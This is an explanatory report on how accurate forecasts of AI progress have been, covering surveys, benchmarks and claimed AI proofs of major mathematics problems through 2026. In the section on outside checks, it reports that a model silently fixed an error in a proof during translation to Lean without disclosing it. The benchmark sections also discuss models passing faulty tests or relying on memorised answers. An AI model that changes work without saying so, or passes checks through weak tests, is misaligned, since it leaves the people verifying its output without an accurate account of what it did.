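In August and September 2025, 277 experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave the probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The median was 60%, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more.

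In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd cautions that formal confirmation may take several years. If the proof holds, the experts who said 81% will have done better than those who said 30%, but the median of 60% will still look reasonable, because the forecast was for a solution at any time up to 2040. The timing is more surprising. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls woefully off. He had expected AI to find it much harder to have new ideas than to answer hard questions whose answers were already known.

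The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claims that this has more or less happened. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the institute's account of the forecast, objecting that the institute's blog post made the company's superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did.

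### AI 2027, a forecast that ran ahead of events

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as their best guess at how AI might develop from that year on. In their scenario, AI automates AI research during 2027 and goes on to exceed human abilities. The scenario includes many figures that people could check.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the numerical predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario, estimating the pace of progress on each relative to the scenario's schedule. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, a development that takes ten months in the scenario takes more than fifteen in reality.

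The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the least accurate. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. Valuations of AI companies also fell short of the forecast, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded it. The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Such predictions are easy to grade in one's own favour, and a reader complained that one of them, that companies would update their models "frequently", was too vague to grade.

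The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, most of which was growing roughly on schedule. The team chose to average over categories so that computing power would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally instead gives an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace in the graph the team originally published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central run of the model behind the graph, progress was at 104% of the predicted pace.

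The scenario also received a low mark for its forecast of how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario before METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had therefore been too high. Some of the shortfall in this category thus came from that initial overestimate and had little to do with the pace of later progress.

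Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their scenario saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year falls before the median when a forecaster thinks an event could come soon but might take decades. By their own probabilities, then, progress was more likely to be slower than the scenario than faster, so it would be unfair to compare the scenario directly with the medians from the AI Digest survey or the expert panel.

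The shortfall shrank during 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's expected dates slightly earlier, and Todd cites it as putting the overall pace at 70% to 90%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress might now be ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that these figures would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

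The forecasting team was surprised too. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. The team had moved its expected dates later during 2025, when progress looked slow compared with the scenario, and may have overcorrected. But METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and covers only one company. It is also a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, so the 65% and the five months do not measure the same thing.

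### Forecasts for 2026, and who was closest

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so final scores are not yet available. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, checked her own forecasts for that year and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. For 2026, she chose ten tasks and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the others.

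Cotra judged in August on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI had already done two of the five easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon video game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. She thought it could probably do a third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph request. Among the harder tasks, AI had produced proofs good enough for a leading mathematics journal, though the accompanying writing perhaps fell short, and no AI had organised a wedding.

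Her probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December, and it had arguably completed three or four by mid-August. This fits her impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead, but that figure is too exact to draw from ten loosely worded tasks. She scored the tasks with help from two AI models, and she warns that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

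Overly optimistic forecasts are harder to score because they seldom included a number. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but he didn't name a test. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", and that deadline hasn't passed. When enthusiasts did give a number, it could be far too high. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims, includes a forecast on X that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

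Todd thinks company leaders overestimated the pace of AI progress only slightly, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The order of these three groups seems less certain than he suggests, because the superforecasters did slightly better than the experts on time horizons. On the benchmark questions scored so far, the panel's experts, its superforecasters and the public all underestimated progress. The AI Digest respondents were about right for 2025, except on Cybench and OSWorld, while *AI 2027* overestimated progress for that year.

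Todd attributes his errors to two causes, which may also apply to others on the panel. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new trend. Second, he misread low scores. When scores grow by a constant multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect just a few more points the next year.

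## Surveys of AI researchers on when tasks would be feasible

Steinhardt had no recorded forecasts from typical machine-learning researchers, but AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, had been collecting them since 2016. In its surveys, published AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or proving new theorems. The oldest estimates are now ten years old, and many of them can be checked against what happened.

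### How the surveys work

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The first two rounds went to authors at two leading conferences, and the last two to authors at five conferences and a journal.

In the 2023 survey round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about 39 tasks, 32 of which came from the 2016 survey with minor edits. Each respondent got four tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year.

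Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another for how far it stretches over time. They then averaged the curves for each task:

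F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

Here n is the number of respondents, and F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the task will be feasible within t years. The published date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

That date can differ greatly from the average of the respondents' own dates. Suppose one researcher gives a task a 50% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 10, while another gives it a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. Their curves average 50% at year 10, so the group's date is 10 years away, but their own 50% dates average 22.5 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

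*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds. It covered a similar group, including some people who had answered in 2016. Respondents to the 2019 survey gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey defined this as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks, a looser standard than AI Impacts' requirement of every task. Even so, the date was almost the same as the 2061 that AI Impacts found for high-level machine intelligence in 2016.

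Expectations hardly moved for several years after that. The AI Impacts date was still 2060 in 2022, but by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, but the answers don't reflect AI results from 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a date of 2042, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The puzzling gap between the two kinds of date has appeared in every round.

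### Scoring the 2016 forecasts in early 2023

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the survey's forecasts for 32 tasks against what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, but "feasible" meant that a laboratory could build the system within a year. He therefore subtracted a year and scored what respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

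He first estimated by eye how likely the median respondent had thought each milestone was by then. He put four milestones at about 5%, 14 at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%. The expected number of milestones is the sum of these probabilities:

4 × 0.05 + 14 × 0.15 + 6 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.90 = 9.35

Respondents had therefore expected AI to reach about nine milestones, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. If AI researchers always underestimated progress, AI should have reached many more milestones than they expected. Levermore's judgements were partly subjective, and he gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the true number, so respondents could have underestimated progress substantially or overestimated it slightly.

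The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Levermore also calculated how the score would change if respondents had forecast later or earlier dates. Making every milestone 1.5 times as far away would have worsened the score to 0.27, and bringing every milestone closer by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.26. With a factor of 1.2, the scores were 0.25 for later forecasts and 0.21 for earlier ones. This suggests that the original forecasts were, if anything, a little too late, but 32 questions are too few to be sure of such a small difference.

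Someone who gave each of the 32 tasks the same 29% chance would also have expected about nine milestones, and would have scored about 0.215. The respondents' knowledge of which tasks were easier improved on that only modestly, giving a score of 0.19. That knowledge did help, because the score was 0.31 when Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, although he tried this only once. His method was also slightly unfair to the respondents. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he scored them as having said 10%.

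The total was accurate partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. In Levermore's assessment, AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Errors in different categories also roughly cancelled out in the Metaculus tournament.

Some scoring choices understated how much later than the actual dates the researchers' forecasts were. Levermore counted only publicly disclosed achievements, so he may have missed some that laboratories kept private. He also scored only the respondents who had named a year for each given probability. Respondents who had instead given probabilities for fixed years tended to expect progress later, and the dates that AI Impacts publishes combine both groups.

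The larger limitation is that Levermore scored the forecasts as of early 2022. In 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. A researcher who had expected this in 2026 would also have given it a low probability of happening by early 2022, so both would have scored well despite forecasts 24 years apart. His result is good evidence about milestones researchers thought were near, but provides little evidence about those they thought were decades away.

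### The milestones in October 2026

The table compares forecast dates for ten milestones with their current status. The 2016 survey's dates come from its journal paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and are rounded to the nearest year. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues give exact numbers only for the tasks expected to take longest and show the others on a chart, so "by 2033" means the date was within ten years. The statuses are judgements based on public results, and "disputed" means the answer depends on how strictly one reads the question.

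| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2023 | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | By 2033 | Met by early 2023 |
| Build a website that handles payments | Not asked | By 2028 | Probably met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | By 2033 | Probably met |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed |
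| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | 2050 | Disputed |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | By 2033 | Met for widely spoken languages |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2024 | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, working from video of the screen | 2022 | By 2033 | Disputed |
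| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Do a truck driver's whole job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Shown only on a chart | Not met |

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, well above the best human entrant. The model took the test after the problems were public, so its score is weaker evidence than one earned alongside the human entrants. But several systems earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which makes it hard to believe that AI is still decades away from the Putnam standard. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers had already moved their forecast for reaching that standard at least 17 years earlier.

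It is unclear whether AI has met the theorem milestone. Cotra judged some of AI's proofs good enough for a leading journal, but the survey question also required the system to produce them routinely and to come up with the theorems itself. OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution, which bears on the last mathematics milestone, is still unconfirmed. The question for that milestone also allowed famous open problems outside the prize list, but it required a solution without further human input.

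If AI has met both, it did so about 19 and 24 years before the dates from 2023. That doesn't mean the researchers had ruled it out. A simple curve of the kind Grace and colleagues fitted, with an even chance at 22 years, gives about a 9% chance within the first three years:

1 − 0.5^(3/22) ≈ 0.09

The same calculation for the 27-year forecast gives about 7%. These figures are only illustrations because the averaged survey curves have different shapes, but they suggest that a surprise this large would occur roughly once in ten or fifteen forecasts. As with the tournament forecasts, the two surprises aren't independent.

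AI outran the forecasts less dramatically in code. It was writing simple Python programs before 2024, the date forecast in the 2016 survey, and the translation forecast was also about right or slightly late. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of building the payment site by 2028. Current coding systems can write the parts of such a site, but the task was to build a complete one, with secure payments, from a specification and without further human help. The question included no standard for security or reliability, so it is difficult to say when AI first passed.

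Forecasts for games and robots were too early, at least on a strict reading. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players, but that doesn't show it could beat the best players, and it received information about the game directly instead of watching video. Companies have shown robots folding clothes, but a demonstration with selected garments doesn't establish that a robot can fold any garment as fast as a shop worker. If robots still can't do that, the 2016 forecast was at least four years too early. The forecast date for truck driving is 2027. Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, but driving certain routes is far from doing the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people.

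The 2023 dates for the older tasks need some care because Grace and colleagues included all 32 tasks from 2016, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. The fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so they can't show that a respondent thought a task was already feasible. Researchers in 2023 may have known that ChatGPT could write a sorting program, but their answers would still have produced a future date for it.

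### What researchers thought would be hardest

In 2023, researchers expected only six of the 39 tasks to be more than ten years away. The furthest were solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27 years), proving publishable theorems (22 years), and researching and writing a good machine-learning paper (19 years). The others were installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years), replicating a good machine-learning paper (12 years), and working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years). Wiring a house was the only physical task among the six. Researchers expected machines to do it five years before they could prove publishable theorems, which was the wrong order if AI has already met the theorem milestone.

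Grace and colleagues asked 774 AI researchers which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over. Computing and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, media and sport with 39.

This looks badly mistaken now that AI has made some of its fastest gains in code and mathematics, but the answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Only about one in eight of those asked gave an answer in the top category. The respondents also work in computing and know what is difficult about their own jobs better than what is difficult about nursing or plumbing. Some may have reasoned that people will still need AI researchers until machines have automated everything else. The question was also about whole occupations, and AI could become very good at writing code long before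 it could do everything a programmer does.

As AI improved between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both surveys and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The surveys were fourteen months apart, so the average task was about 2.2 years closer in the second survey than in the first. That change was substantial, but much smaller than the later surprises in mathematics.

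### Who answered

These results would be less informative if the respondents had unusual views. In 2023 Grace and colleagues sent invitations to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. They described the subject only vaguely to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong opinions about AI's future. They also offered $50 after a trial showed that payment increased responses. In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%, according to Portfolio.

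The researchers looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the 2023 results much. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, and authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. People who responded may still have differed in opinion from otherwise similar people who didn't. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. If so, the profession as a whole may have expected mathematical breakthroughs even later than the survey suggests.

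Another gap in the sample may have had the opposite effect. AI Impacts finds participants through published papers, and leading AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences it uses. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented in the latest round. Those researchers can see unreleased systems, so they might well have given earlier dates.

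In the 2023 survey, respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, while citation counts and time in the field made no significant difference. A change in the mix of respondents could therefore move the forecast dates even if nobody changed their mind.

### How the wording changed the answers

The form of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of respondents. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

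Forecasts for individual tasks also depend on how the question is asked. In 2016 the median respondent who was asked for a year expected AI to have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years. When others were asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. But Levermore compared ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for only five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

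Differences like these are large enough to account for an error of a few years, so little can be concluded from the Python or translation forecasts. They can't so easily explain the errors in mathematics. Even if different wording had halved the 22-year forecast for publishable theorems, the forecast date would still have been 2034.

A question's wording also affects how easy it is to score. The telephone-banking question requires a system to do the job "without annoying customers more than humans", and establishing that would take a survey of customers. The question about fine-tuning, or further training, an existing language model is much easier to settle because the new model must score higher on a benchmark chosen beforehand. Feasibility is also hard to judge because outsiders seldom know what a laboratory could have built if it had tried. Levermore suggested that questions about what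 AI has done would be easier to score.

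## Test results in code and mathematics, and what they show

The best scores on four well-known code and mathematics benchmarks rose by more than 50 percentage points in under four years. Each test of a new model on a benchmark gives a new score, whereas it is often hard to say whether a task has become "feasible".

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 6.9% (2021) | 94.8% (start of 2025) |
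| SWE-bench, then SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | About 2% (2023) | 80.9% (end of 2025) |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer programming tasks) | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (its hardest mathematics problems) | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

How far these figures reflect a gain in ability depends on whether the tasks were sound, whether the models had seen them in training, and how much computing power each attempt used.

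### SWE-bench and its faulty tasks

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change that must pass tests it can't see. Some of the original tests rejected good repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The 2% and 80.9% scores therefore come from different sets of tasks, and dropping unclear tasks probably raised scores.

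OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required details the problem description never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

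The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked out, which were ones that models often failed. That amounts to about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others and none of those would score 83.6%, and the best score was already close to that. To reach 88%, the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, a model would have had to pass at least 22 of the faulty problems. This may partly explain why a sensible forecast turned out too high.

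Exposure to the problems in training, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much of the benchmark three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure, but it didn't estimate how many points exposure had added. A score of 80.9% could therefore understate or overstate what a model can do.

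OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found that it had similar problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated review with a final human check marked 27.4% of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 34.1%, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are faulty. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that could let an incomplete solution pass.

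If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solved all the sound ones and none of the faulty ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the faulty tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed unstated requirements or remembered the answers.

The faults are less likely to explain the rise from 23.3%, because the tasks did not change over those eight months. Exposure could explain some of it, but OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Most of the 57-point gain is therefore probably real improvement at this kind of task, although 80.3% is a poor measure of the level reached. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

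OpenAI conducted both audits, and it competes on these benchmarks and might benefit from retiring one on which it no longer leads. But it published examples that anyone can inspect, and Epoch AI separately rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September 2026.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons avoid the problem of a fixed maximum, at least for a while. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

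p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, 80% for a one-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. Task length is the time a human would need, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in minutes.

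METR measured a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with several doublings a year.

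METR estimated only that the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers any higher figure unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and few of its tasks take people more than 16 hours. If a model completes almost every task in the set, horizons of 20 and 60 hours would fit the results nearly equally well, and results on a handful of long tasks could determine which fits better. METR's trend is good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but it can't show whether that pace has continued.

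### The Olympiads and FrontierMath

Once models had nearly saturated MATH, people looked to the International Mathematical Olympiad for harder problems. Epoch AI argued that people could learn little from the gold-medal scores of 2025, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and failed the one rated 50. Google had already announced in May that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national competition, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. A problem rated 35 or 40 would have been a useful test of the new models, but the 2025 exam didn't contain one.

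Chen's ratings are one person's judgement, but the solutions support Epoch AI's argument. In four of the five, the models mostly followed the obvious route or worked through a long calculation. On the easiest problem, where a person can see the key step from a picture, they needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because they had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

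Several systems earned full marks at the Olympiad in 2026, which partly answers the objection because they solved every problem. How much this adds depends on how hard the hardest problem was. If its difficulty was about 40, a specialised system had already solved a problem that hard in 2024, but if it was about 50, the 2026 systems did something that no system could do in 2025. Because several systems now earn full marks, the Olympiad can no longer distinguish between the best ones.

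Epoch AI's FrontierMath reached the same point two months later. Its hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it opened in July 2025. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Errors alone could hardly explain the early score of 5%, so the gain was real. But they may have lowered scores in between, including the 40.7% on FrontierMath that AI Digest used to grade its 2025 survey.

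Differences in computing power also make mathematics scores hard to compare. When the testing group MathArena ran publicly available models on the 2025 Olympiad, it had each model attempt every problem 32 times and choose one answer by comparing attempts in knockout rounds. Epoch AI estimates that this took ten to a hundred times as much computing as a single attempt, and says that it gave MathArena much better results. A professor in California claimed to have got a gold-medal performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training, by organising its attempts differently, but nobody had independently confirmed this when Epoch AI wrote. An improvement from one year to the next can therefore come from a better model, more computing power or both.

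### Claimed solutions to open problems

Unsolved problems are a harder test, since a model can't have memorised the answers and no examiner selected the problems to be within reach. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a finite set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with results that formal proof checkers accepted.

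OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations followed on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The prize question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's unreleased model described a shrinking, spiralling vortex whose speed becomes infinite in finite time while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says this proves statements C and D of the official problem.

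Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, finding the proof in 88 hours and producing 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that a customer would have paid about $22 million for this work. The result therefore shows what was feasible for a very well-resourced laboratory, which is the standard in the AI Impacts surveys, but not what an ordinary mathematician could get from the same model.

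It is also uncertain how much the agents relied on other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for almost a year with AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI began its attempt only after news of their work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions with its programming tool, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says it acted on rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. If the model was trained on Buckmaster's drafts, that would be a concern even though the problem was unsolved, but there is no evidence so far that it was.

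On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers about one problem, the model produced results that met this standard for about 9% of the problems. An average result took as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less than Navier–Stokes took. The manuscripts may therefore be better evidence than Navier–Stokes of what a model can do routinely, if most of them are correct.

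Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the limits of fast algorithms, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The last result is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the mass gap, remains open.

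The most famous result came from Anthropic. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. The proof therefore wouldn't meet the AI Impacts milestone for long-standing problems, which excluded further human input. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which others are still checking.

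### Checks by outside mathematicians

All these claims came from the companies or people who produced the results, and outsiders have checked some much more thoroughly than others. Many of the checks use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that software can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved matches the original problem and that the code adds no extra assumptions.

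The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day dozens of people had compiled it without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

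OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has had a more mixed reception. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* had found no announcement that anyone outside the company had audited the proof's Lean code. Two days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. Then Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the code with OpenAI's 166-page paper and found that the two don't match.

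In one place, the paper claims that bounds on a function's first m + 4 derivatives suffice to bound m derivatives of a related function. The Lean code proves a weaker result, which requires bounds on the first m + 5, and uses a different argument. To show how such a mismatch can arise, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra corrected the error without mentioning it and produced a valid proof, so the compiled code did not show whether the original argument was correct.

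This weakens the case for OpenAI's paper but not for its theorem. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the result. Anders Hansen told Hindustan Times much the same. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is what matters for judging whether AI can solve such a problem. But mathematicians who want to learn from the solution need a readable argument they can trust, and NPR found that they had learned very little from it so far.

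OpenAI chose five outside physicists to check the Yang–Mills proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, after checking that roughly a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. But according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished, and the physicists don't claim to understand it fully. Their approval is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own word, but weaker than the open checking of the Riemann proof.

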